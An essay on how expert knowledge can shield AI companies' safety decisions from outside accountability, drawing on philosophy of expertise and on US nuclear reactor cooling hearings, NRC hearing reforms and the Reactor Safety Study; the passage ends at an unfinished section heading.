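# Technical expertise as a barrier to accountability in AI safety decisions

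## How expert knowledge can block accountability

People who decide whether a technology is safe usually know more about it than the people they answer to. Engineers judge reactors, surgeons judge operations and bankers judge the risks their banks take, while the neighbours, patients and savers affected can rarely check the experts' reasoning. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar decisions about their models.

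A company that wants to sell access to a new model might have its specialists test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If they conclude that the risk is low and the company releases the model, a legislator who doubts the conclusion has little way to check it. The company holds the model, the test questions and the results, and even if she obtained all three, she would need her own specialists to interpret them. The company's specialists may well be right, but she would hear the same assurance from qualified people if they were mistaken.

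### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation in which a decision-maker must explain a decision to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough to show whether a given official or agency was accountable.

Bovens called the decision-maker the actor, and used the term forum for the person or body the actor must answer to, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor first informs the forum of what it did and justifies it. The forum then questions the actor about its conduct and whether the information it gave was adequate. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, a veto or bad publicity. Bovens included consequences in the definition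 of accountability because an actor who risks nothing is only handing over information, though some scholars would leave them out. The forum need not impose the penalty itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it.

Transparency alone does not make a company accountable. A company may post a risk report (a document arguing how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm) on its website without accounting to anyone for it, if no particular forum examines the report and nobody at the company has to answer questions about it.

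A forum's lack of technical knowledge does the most harm at the questioning stage. The company can explain its decision at length in a hearing, but a forum that does not understand the tests cannot tell which questions matter or whether the company has answered them. It must then judge the explanation by whether it trusts the speaker. Without a view of its own, the forum also has no grounds for a penalty until something goes visibly wrong, and a penalty imposed after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. All of Bovens's stages can be formally completed without anyone outside the company having examined the decision.

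AI also makes it harder to establish who should answer for a harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) applied Bovens's definition to machine-learning systems and drew four questions from it: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Responsibility is hard to trace because so many people contribute to such a system, and developers can dismiss a failure as the kind of bug all software has. An outsider who cannot follow the engineering will struggle to dispute either excuse.

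### Five ways expertise blocks challenge

Experts need not intend to escape scrutiny for their knowledge to have that effect. It happens in at least five ways.

1. Experts can call a value judgment technical. A value judgment is a choice about what matters or how much risk is acceptable, which technical knowledge alone cannot settle. A welfare agency that uses software to score families for risk may, in an example from Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, mark whole types of family as risky under the cover of neutral measurement.
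2. They can withhold the data or the model. A company might publish its model's score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and keep back the questions, the answers and the model itself.
3. They can deny outsiders standing, meaning a recognised right to speak on the matter. Politicians sometimes deny it to themselves, as when the US congressman Ted Lieu said that legislators "lack the necessary knowledge" to set rules for AI, a remark that Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, quoted with some alarm.
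4. They can draw the reviewers from the same small circle. Of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee in 2023, Mittelsteadt counted 22 who were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.
5. They can present a number without its uncertainty. A company could report no failures in 50 trials and omit that a model which fails once in every hundred trials would get through 50 without a failure about 60 per cent of the time.

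More disclosure would help when data are withheld or uncertainty goes unreported, but it would do little for a legislator whom nobody thinks entitled to an opinion, or for a review panel whose members share their methods, their standards of evidence and their likely future employers. Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes much of AI governance as a politics that experts conduct among themselves in standards bodies and professional communities. Some exclusion is probably unavoidable, because a profession that let anyone in would have no experts to consult. Discussing how scientists organise their work, the sociologist and philosopher Stephen Turner observed in *Massive Error* (2019) that barriers to entry are hard to separate from the idea of expertise.

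### The case for deference

Deference means accepting an expert's conclusion without being able to check the reasons for it. Everyone does this constantly, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued that they should. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, and he doubted that he had the mathematical ability to do it for some, such as relativity.

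Hardwig argued that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. The layperson checks that the expert has inquired properly, without repeating the inquiry. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of its authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. He thought that someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who trusted the right people.

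He concluded from this that a layperson may raise an objection but must let the expert decide whether it is any good, because only the expert understands enough to judge. If that holds for the legislator and the AI company, her questions are little more than suggestions. The communication scholar Charles Willard (1990), in *Authority*, accepted that public decision-makers cannot avoid depending on experts, but added that deference to them tends to close off debate.

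Interference by people who do not understand a subject also does harm. A forum that blocks a safe product deprives users of its benefits. Demands for more evidence are expensive to meet. By a 1990s estimate, a single two-year cancer study on 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. Governments that lack technical staff also fail at their own work, and Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, cites the botched 2013 launch of the US health insurance website Healthcare.gov. He wants more technical knowledge in government but objects to giving technologists sole charge of questions outside their field. When Congress set up a task force on shared computing resources for AI research, it required the 12 leaders to be technical experts, although the main question, whether the cost of computing kept newcomers out of the market, was one for economists. The task force's 104-page report had two paragraphs on that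 question.

Hardwig also set limits on his argument. It covers only claims for which there can be evidence, so it gives experts no authority over how much risk a society should accept. And he allowed laypeople to refuse deference when they have grounds to think that an expert has a stake in the outcome, is hiding a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among fellow experts, who can test each other's arguments directly, but an outsider may have nothing else to go on. The exception is a large one here because a company's safety specialists work for a firm that earns money from the release. This conflict of interest does not show that they are wrong, but it gives a forum good reason to look for further evidence about whom to believe.

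### Choosing between experts who disagree

The legislator is in a slightly better position if a second expert contradicts the first. She still cannot judge the science, but she can compare the two experts. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to do this: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

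The obvious way for a novice to judge between experts is by their arguments, but much of what experts say in support of a view is as obscure to a novice as the view itself. Goldman thought a novice could still learn something from the way a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves serious objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Fluency is a poor guide, because a well-coached witness can also be fluent. When both experts work for the same company, however, there may be no debate to watch, because they disagree in a meeting and the public gets one statement. Experts with the same training may argue in the open and still never question an assumption they both learned as students.

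Counting heads looks more promising, and here Goldman used some probability theory. Suppose that expert X says a model is safe. How much this should move a listener depends on how much likelier X is to say so when the model really is safe than when it is not. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the strength of their combined testimony is

P(X says safe | safe) / P(X says safe | unsafe) × P(Y says safe | X says safe, safe) / P(Y says safe | X says safe, unsafe).

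The first fraction is X's contribution and the second is what Y adds. If X calls 90 per cent of safe models safe, but also 30 per cent of unsafe ones, the first fraction is 0.9 divided by 0.3, which is 3. A listener who began with even odds and hears X call a model safe should now think it 75 per cent likely that the model is safe. If Y is equally accurate, judges independently and also calls the model safe, the second fraction is also 3, and the listener should move to 90 per cent. But if Y goes along with X 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the model is safe, the second fraction is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is 1. The listener should then stay at 75 per cent, even if a hundred more colleagues like Y agree.

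A second reviewer doesn't have to ignore the first reviewer's opinion. If the second studies the first's reasons, looks for flaws the first missed and then agrees, that agreement is useful because the second reviewer might have caught a mistake. The value of a company's internal review therefore depends on whether the reviewers would have rejected a bad model. This is doubtful if reviewers at the same company depend on the same managers or the same test results.

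Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treated a degree as a form of agreement, since examiners award it to people who have mastered the methods and basic beliefs that the examiners accept. Two experts from the same school therefore have the approval of the same examiners. Their degrees may show that both are competent, but don't help anyone choose between them or spot an error in what the school teaches.

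An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies paid for by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies. If two experts share an employer, an outsider can't use this kind of evidence to choose between them, but has reason to trust both somewhat less. A bias shared by a whole field is worse, because the people who might point it out have it too. An expert with a stake in the outcome can still be correct, as the political theorists Cathrine Holst and Anders Molander stress in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*.

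Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence of whether to trust them. In 2001 hardly anyone could have checked a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to. An expert who is repeatedly right about things that others can later check has earned some trust. The test works even if experts share an employer or training, because the outcome is independent of both. It is harder to apply to AI because the most important predictions concern rare disasters. A company that has released five models without a catastrophe may have judged the risks well or been lucky, and five releases are too few to tell which. Its record on smaller forecasts, such as what a new model will be able to do, would be more informative if it published them in advance.

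Holst and Molander are less hopeful than Goldman about what a lone novice can do with any of this. They think she usually ends up trusting experts to correct one another, so the practical task is to build institutions that give experts reason to do so.

### How much evidence is enough

Even an honest expert with an excellent record has to decide when the evidence is good enough to act on. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that this decision involves values. She took the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Unless the safety test itself improves, a stricter standard of proof means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and a looser standard does the reverse. Where to set the standard therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be.

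In an example with invented numbers, two companies run the same test on the same model, and both conclude there is a 2 per cent chance it is dangerous. Both rate the harm of needlessly holding back a safe model as 1. They differ only in how bad they think it would be to release a dangerous one.

| Cost of releasing a dangerous model | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of holding back | Decision |
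|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | Release |
| 100 | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | Hold back |

Both companies read the test correctly. The decision depends on whether a dangerous release is more than 49 times as bad as a needless delay, and experts cannot answer that question from their training in computer science or biology. If either company announced only that its experts had found the model safe, or unsafe, the public would not see that the company had made this judgment.

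The philosopher Ernan McMullin argued roughly that scientists should report the 2 per cent and let others weigh the consequences, which would suit this example well. Douglas answered that scientists make many such choices before there is any figure to report. Her main case was a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and looked for tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and reached different counts each time. In the last review, seven experts could not agree how to classify some of the growths, so they voted, and four votes out of seven decided the classification. A pathologist classifying a doubtful growth risks either leaving the public exposed by calling it harmless or burdening industry needlessly by calling it cancerous. The regulator who receives the final count does not see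 these judgements. The study also had only 50 rats at each dose, too few to detect a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred.

Douglas argued that someone has to weigh the mistakes, but she did not think that values could replace evidence, and she approved of precautions such as hiding from pathologists which animals had received the chemical. Holst and Molander add that facts and values remain logically distinct even where policy mixes them. Even if a forum cannot check the 2 per cent figure, it can use this distinction to ask what the company counted as a serious harm, how it treated doubtful results and what level of risk would have stopped the release.

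### Expert authority and democratic equality

Turner has repeatedly asked whether citizens can govern themselves when so much depends on knowledge that few of them have. He traces the worry to the French philosopher Condorcet, who saw that progress seemed to require rule by the most enlightened and that this conflicted with equality (Turner, in *Expertise, “Scientification,” and the Authority of Science*). In *Liberal democracy 3.0*, Turner (2003) framed the problem as a choice. Either citizens do not really govern by discussion that all can follow, or there is no genuine knowledge that only a few can follow.

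In *What is the Problem with Experts?*, Turner (2001) separated two complaints about expertise. The first is that it may create inequalities that make citizen rule a sham. The second is that a state that gives special status to experts' opinions may no longer be neutral between its citizens' views. Turner concluded that expertise and liberal democracy are compatible in principle, partly because the public has the last word on whom to believe, and many people who claim expertise never win acceptance.

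Public acceptance of expertise varies a good deal. Turner also sorted experts by who recognises them, according to a summary in P2P Foundation's *Experts*. Nearly everyone recognises physicists and doctors, while only members of a sect recognise its theologians. Other experts address the public with backing from parties who want their opinion to prevail. An AI company's safety specialists partly resemble both physicists, because their field has results that anyone can see, and experts with backers. Public acceptance of a field also doesn't extend to every decision made within it. A citizen can trust physics and still want the designer of a particular reactor to answer for it.

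Bogiatzis-Gibbons would go further and give citizens a direct say over where AI is used, for example through citizens' assemblies. He concedes that such bodies need advice from competing experts, or experts will capture them. How well laypeople handle technical evidence is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it.

Disputes over expert decisions are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each: who had the knowledge, what they claimed, who challenged them, how, and what changed. In the dispute over the dioxin slides, Dow's toxicologists read the slides first and reported how many tumours they found at each dose. The US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned a second reading, and the paper industry paid for a third. Neither had to repeat the experiment, because the slides still existed for other pathologists to examine. The counts changed, and after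 the industry's reading the state of Maine relaxed its regulation. Whether the change in Maine was a correction or a mistake depends on which pathologists were right about the doubtful growths.

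## The United States hearings on emergency reactor cooling, 1972–1973

In January 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed the country's nuclear power plants, opened a public hearing on whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work in an accident. Nobody had tested it in a full-size reactor. The commission, its laboratories and the four companies that built reactors held nearly all the evidence, while their critics were citizens' groups advised by a few scientists. The hearing was the first at which those critics could question the experts in public about how the AEC had made its safety policy.

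### Why large reactors needed emergency cooling

In most US power reactors the fuel sits inside thin zirconium tubes, called cladding, and water flowing past the tubes carries away the heat. The fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops, because radioactive material in it continues to decay. If a large cooling pipe breaks, the water rushes out and the fuel overheats. An emergency core cooling system then sprays or floods the core with water to keep the fuel from melting.

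The water has to arrive quickly. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, producing more heat as well as hydrogen, which can explode. The reaction also makes the cladding brittle. If the tubes shatter and the fuel collapses into a heap, water can no longer circulate through it, so water that arrives too late may not cool the fuel at all.

The AEC had at first relied on the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, to hold in radioactive material if everything else failed. That confidence ended in 1966, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history written for the AEC's successor. Companies were applying to build much larger reactors, whose cores would give off more heat after shutdown, and experts could no longer be sure that the building would withstand a meltdown. In 1967, a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that a molten core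 might break through containment within a few hours to a few days. Protecting the public from the worst accidents now depended mainly on emergency cooling.

The AEC published Ergen's report in a way that attracted little notice. It left the findings out of its press release and withdrew the report's serial number, which made copies harder to get.

### The commission as promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. The agency also made nuclear weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) describes these duties as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible", and an early licensing case supports this description. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of Detroit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor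 Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, privately told the AEC that too little was known to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted the construction permit anyway. In 1957 Congress required the committee to review every reactor application and the AEC to publish the committee's reports.

The double role also affected what the AEC chose to find out. Its main cooling experiment, which would deliberately make a small test reactor in Idaho lose its coolant, fell years behind schedule. In 1967 the contractor expected to finish the tests with nuclear fuel in 1972, but by early 1970 the AEC did not expect them to start until late 1974. Poor management and a change of design caused much of the delay. The AEC was also short of money and gave priority to the breeder reactor, a new type that would make more fuel than it used. Spending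 on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

Budget officials asked why the AEC needed more safety research on reactors that it was already licensing as safe. The manufacturers thought much of the research unnecessary and did not want to pay for it. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force, complained that the AEC was studying very unlikely accidents. The advisory committee disagreed and asked for more experiments, but it could not require them.

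### The failed tests and the interim criteria

In November and December 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a small electrically heated model of a reactor. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant, but about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The tests did not show that a real system would fail, because the model differed too much from a power plant. Its core was nine inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop where a commercial plant had two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. But nobody had predicted the result, and the AEC used the same prediction methods to judge real systems.

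Experiments at Oak Ridge also cast doubt on the manufacturers' view that cladding would survive as long as it stayed below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. The researchers found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or after 35 minutes at 1,950.

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, set a task force to work on the problem and wanted no public discussion until it reported. The agency did not even tell the congressional committee that oversaw it until two members heard about the trouble on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971. The next month, before the task force had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria that took effect at once. Owners had to show by calculation that, after a loss of coolant:

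- the cladding would get no hotter than 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit (1,260 degrees Celsius);
- no more than 1 per cent of it would react with water or steam;
- the core would cool before the cladding became brittle.

Because of the Idaho tests, manufacturers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying would be lost. To comply, some plants would have to run below full power, by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent at Turkey Point in Florida and 2 per cent at one of the Indian Point reactors near New York. The utilities disliked this, but the manufacturers did not think the criteria unreasonable.

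Walker concluded that the AEC had acted so fast mainly for political reasons. More than fifty plant applications were waiting, some regions were short of electricity, and Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing delays. In his view, the AEC could have waited for more test results if safety had been its chief concern. The agency's engineers did believe the criteria were cautious. The criteria assumed, for instance, that the largest pipe would break completely and that all the fuel would become equally hot.

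### How the hearing worked

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, had by then turned to nuclear power. In July 1971 it published a report that called emergency cooling systems "likely to fail" and asked for a halt to new operating licences. It was also opposing a licence for the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts and had raised 31 safety objections. According to the federal appeals court's decision in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1974), the three-member board hearing the Pilgrim case rejected 17 of these and accepted only one for a hearing. Most of the rest challenged the AEC's regulations or cooling criteria.

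In late November 1971 the AEC announced a general hearing on whether to make the interim criteria permanent. The Pilgrim board then refused to consider the UCS's challenges to them, saying the UCS could raise them at the general hearing. This gave the critics a national audience but took the question out of the one case in which it might have stopped a plant. Pilgrim received its licence in September 1972, while the general hearing was still going on. Another licensing board, considering an Indian Point reactor, had announced in December 1971 that it did not know enough about emergency cooling to grant a licence.

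*Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), describes who took part in the hearing. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) appointed a board of its own employees to take the evidence. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four US reactor manufacturers, a group of 18 utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of sixty citizens' groups whose technical arm was the UCS. The oral testimony filled 20,000 pages of transcript, and the written documents filled about 20,000 more. The board sent this record to the commissioners, who announced their decision at the end of December 1973, almost two years after the hearing opened.

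Cross-examination made the hearing a form of adversarial review, in which the reviewers' task is to find what is wrong with a safety argument. Experts writing a report can choose which questions to answer, but a witness under cross-examination has to say which experiment supports a figure, how closely the experiment resembled a real plant and whether colleagues agree. The other side can follow up an evasive answer. Few of the citizens' groups could have cross-examined witnesses this way alone. They needed the UCS's scientists to tell them which questions mattered. That help overcame the difficulty that a forum without technical knowledge faces in Bovens's account of accountability.

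They could question the AEC but not judge it. AEC employees heard the evidence, and the commissioners, who had issued the interim criteria and wanted the industry to grow, decided what it proved. In Bovens's terms, the AEC was both the actor that had to explain its conduct and the forum that judged that conduct.

### Doubts among the commission's own specialists

Many of the critics' objections were also circulating inside the AEC and its laboratories. In 1967, Ergen and a minority of his task force thought that many of the group's conclusions were judgments "rather than solid fact". They considered publishing a dissent, but dropped the idea when their colleagues agreed to revise the text. The AEC then had the task force add more reassurance that severe accidents were unlikely.

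Price's task force of 1971 was divided too. Most members thought its work broadly confirmed that the cooling designs were cautious. Others argued that the computer programs that predicted a system's performance were unproven and unreliable on important points. After the AEC issued the interim criteria, William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote to the agency that his staff doubted a limit of 2,300 degrees would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. The UCS made much the same complaints in public that autumn, calling the limit too high and the computer programs "highly inadequate".

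Cottrell and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) had different interests, so their agreement about the problem is stronger evidence than agreement within one office. Cottrell's laboratory depended on money from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, while the UCS wanted to stop new licences. But Cottrell did not share the UCS's conclusion. He did not predict a catastrophe, and he offered to help the AEC improve the criteria.

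The AEC was also losing people who could have settled the matter. Stephen Hanauer, the chairman of Price's task force, learned in 1971 that eight of the 12 researchers on the supporting tests in Idaho would lose their jobs within months without more money. The laboratory had already dismantled the model that produced the bad results so that it could build a better one. The shortage of funds was not punishment for the bad results, but it had a similar effect on what the AEC could learn.

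At the hearing, some witnesses criticised the interim criteria and asked for stricter ones. The commissioners later acknowledged this disagreement but played it down. In a 1973 order, quoted by the D.C. Circuit in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), they referred to "those few who have reservations about some aspect" of the criteria and pointed out that none of the experts the critics relied on had called for a shutdown. An engineer can doubt a safety margin and still think a plant is safe enough to run, so counting experts for and against closing plants leaves out much of what an engineer could tell the public about the margin.

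### The advisory committee's refusal to testify

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards might have helped the public weigh these views. Its members knew the technology and did not work full-time for the AEC or the industry. They had pressed for years for research on emergency cooling, and had endorsed the interim criteria only as a temporary measure.

On 10 January 1972 C. P. Siess, chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told James Schlesinger, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that neither the committee's members nor its staff should take part in the hearing. He wrote in a three-sentence letter, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), that the public should receive the committee's advice only as written reports that "represent a consensus of the Committee".

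The letter gave no reason, but people usually defend such a rule as a way to protect candour. Experts who expect a lawyer to question them about every remark may keep half-formed doubts to themselves, or keep defending a position because they took it in public. Part-time members may also be unwilling to serve if the work includes days of testimony. A joint report also stops each side at a hearing from presenting its favourite member's opinion as the committee's.

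These are good reasons for closed meetings, but they do less to justify refusing all questions about reports the committee had already published. A consensus report gives the view that every member could accept and hides how far apart they were at the start. This committee's members had disagreed, for example, about whether they could learn much about large power plants from the Idaho test reactor. No one at the hearing could ask how many members thought 2,300 degrees too high, or what test result would have changed their minds. Goldman's calculation showed that the weight of several experts' agreement depends on whether each would have objected to a mistake, which a reader cannot tell from a consensus report. The committee could have kept its discussions private and sent one member to explain its published advice.

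### What the critics won and lost

The commissioners lowered the limit on cladding temperature from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (1,204 degrees Celsius). To limit brittleness, the new rule, which became section 50.46 of the federal nuclear regulations, also added a numerical limit on the reaction with steam, which could consume no more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness anywhere. The commissioners kept the limit of 1 per cent on the overall reaction and the requirement that the core keep a shape that water could cool. Under an appendix on how to do the calculations, manufacturers had to assume 20 per cent more heat from radioactive decay than the standard estimate, and to allow for cladding that swelled and burst. By the D.C. Circuit's count, the new rule kept three of the four interim criteria with changes of wording.

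The AEC lowered the temperature limit, as the critics wanted, but only by 100 degrees. It is hard to know how much the hearing contributed to this change, since the AEC's own specialists had raised the same doubts before it began. The hearing did force the AEC to defend its figures on the public record.

The critics failed to halt licensing, and the courts gave them little help. In the Pilgrim case the UCS argued that a licensing board should weigh all the safety evidence for itself, including on matters that nobody had disputed. The D.C. Circuit upheld the licence. A board had only two technical members, and the judges wrote that it "borders on the ludicrous" to suppose that Congress expected them to evaluate in detail everything the staff and the advisory committee had produced over many months. A board could therefore rely on the staff's review wherever no one objected. This made challengers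 more important, because the board might not check for a mistake that no outsider had noticed.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader was among those who asked the AEC to close twenty plants, or cut their power, because nobody had proved that their emergency cooling would work. The commissioners answered that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, not a guarantee. In 1975 the appeals court agreed. It added that if the AEC had to shut plants whenever a witness at a hearing criticised their safety, the agency could never hold a hearing on improving its standards. The court's point about hearings is fair, but how much assurance is reasonable is a value judgment, and the court left that judgment to the agency. By then Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote nuclear power.

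The industry had complained about cost and delay long before the hearing. In 1966 Robert Richards of General Electric told AEC officials that new cooling requirements were causing "contractual confusion, delays, [and] added cost". Utilities worried most about their construction schedules, and manufacturers about the price of new equipment. When Nader's group first went to court, a district judge refused to close the plants, partly because closing them would harm the utilities and the public economically.

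Later experiments supported the industry's belief that the safety margins were large. The Idaho test reactor ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, and the cladding stayed far below 2,200 degrees. The reactor was much smaller than a commercial one, so its results still had to be scaled up by calculation. In 1988 the NRC amended the rule to let companies use more realistic calculations if they accounted for the uncertainty. Walker wrote that the open questions about emergency cooling eventually proved resolvable, given time and money. The manufacturers seem to have been largely right about the hardware, but they could not have shown it in 1972. The critics were right that the AEC was licensing plants before it had the evidence.

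### Cross-examination in nuclear licensing today

The AEC once believed the law required formal, trial-like hearings in every contested licensing case. Its successor, the NRC, gradually abandoned that view. Federal Register's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) traces the NRC's move away from adversarial hearings to 1983, when the agency began using simpler ones for some licences to handle nuclear materials. It had concluded that technical disputes seldom needed full courtroom procedures. Under the rules it adopted in 2004, most reactor cases go to informal hearings that rely mainly on written evidence. A party that wants to cross-examine a witness must ask the board's permission, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Parties also have little power to demand documents from one another beyond those the rules require them to disclose.

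The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) supported streamlining hearings further. It argued that even after 2004, hearings remained long and expensive and often dealt with matters of little importance to safety. Congress had asked for faster licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to streamline its public hearings.

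The NRC finished its new hearing rule in October 2026, and the rule took effect for new cases in early December. In the investment newsletter *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, Gayed (2026) reported that the evidence stage should now take about 3.5 to 4.5 months, down from nine or more, and that most cases should end within 11 to 13.5 months. Hearings will also start as soon as a board accepts an objection, without waiting for the NRC's staff to finish their technical review, according to an agency release carried by Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

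An early hearing helps challengers in one way, because the staff have not yet committed themselves to a conclusion. But challengers may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's finished analysis. *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the NRC proposal behind the rule, proposed requiring challengers to give more of their technical argument in their first filing and reducing their access to documents. The agency reasoned that more information is now available without a formal demand. A citizens' group that already employs an engineer might manage this, but one that hopes to find out what is wrong by asking questions would struggle.

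Boards may still allow cross-examination, but challengers cannot count on it. The NRC's announcement of the final rule did not mention it. The proposed rule kept independent boards with legal and technical members and let them hold oral sessions when written evidence was not enough.

The advisory committee that stayed away from the 1972 hearings is also getting a smaller role. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that directs the committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the change in a statement carried by Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Concentrating a few experts on unfamiliar designs makes sense if the NRC can tell in advance which issues matter, but the trouble in 1970 came from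 a test result that nobody had expected.

The NRC made these changes without a hearing like the one in 1972. It allowed 30 days for written comments on its proposal to speed up contested cases. In 2025 it had changed several of its rules of practice, including one on the public release of documents, without a comment period, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) noted.

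## Reactor risk figures and their critics: the Reactor Safety Study and Fukushima

In the summer of 1972, while the hearings continued on whether emergency cooling would work, the AEC began a broader study of how likely a serious reactor accident was and how many people it would kill. The study took three years and produced a report nearly a foot thick. Critics struggled to check it until a panel of outside specialists spent a year doing so. In Japan, before the Fukushima accident of 2011, the regulator itself lacked the expertise to check what the power company told it.

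### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

The AEC had wanted such a figure since the 1940s. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC history, describes the rule that the AEC's safety committee used without one. The distance in miles within which nobody should live was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. For a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts, that was five miles. The rule proved unworkable even at Hanford, the isolated site where the government made plutonium for weapons. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried from 1953 to calculate the probability of a disaster from the chances of the small failures that might lead to it. In 1964 its staff admitted that they had not succeeded.

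The AEC chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a new attempt. Congress was due to reconsider the law that limited the industry's liability for accidents, and the AEC wanted to base its advice on the study. Rasmussen's team of about 60 people spent about $4 million. The AEC released their draft in August 1974, and its successor, the NRC, published the final version in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400.

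US commercial plants had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is a reactor-year) without a meltdown, so the team could not estimate the risk by counting meltdowns. Instead, it broke each possible accident into steps small enough to estimate. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. The team took the chance of each small failure from equipment records, or from expert opinion where records were thin. It then multiplied the chances along each path and added up the results for the paths that ended in a melted core.

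In an example with invented numbers, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two pumps can then cool the core. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. The chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, so this path leads to a meltdown once in ten million reactor-years. The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Engineers call it a common cause failure when one event, such as a flood or a careless repair, disables both pumps. If that happens one time in 1,000, a meltdown by this path becomes about eleven times as likely.

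Adding up the real paths, Rasmussen's team put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The country expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, which made the chance about 1 in 200 a year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one meltdown would be

1 − (1 − 1/200)^30 ≈ 0.14, or 14 per cent.

The Reactor Safety Study team thought its accident probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of about five. For meltdowns, that puts the top of the range at about 25 times the bottom.

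| Chance per reactor-year | Chance per year, 100 reactors | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 14% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40 | 53% |

These calculations assume that reactor safety never improves. The team expected newer plants to be safer and warned against projecting its figure to the year 2000.

### The comparison with meteorites

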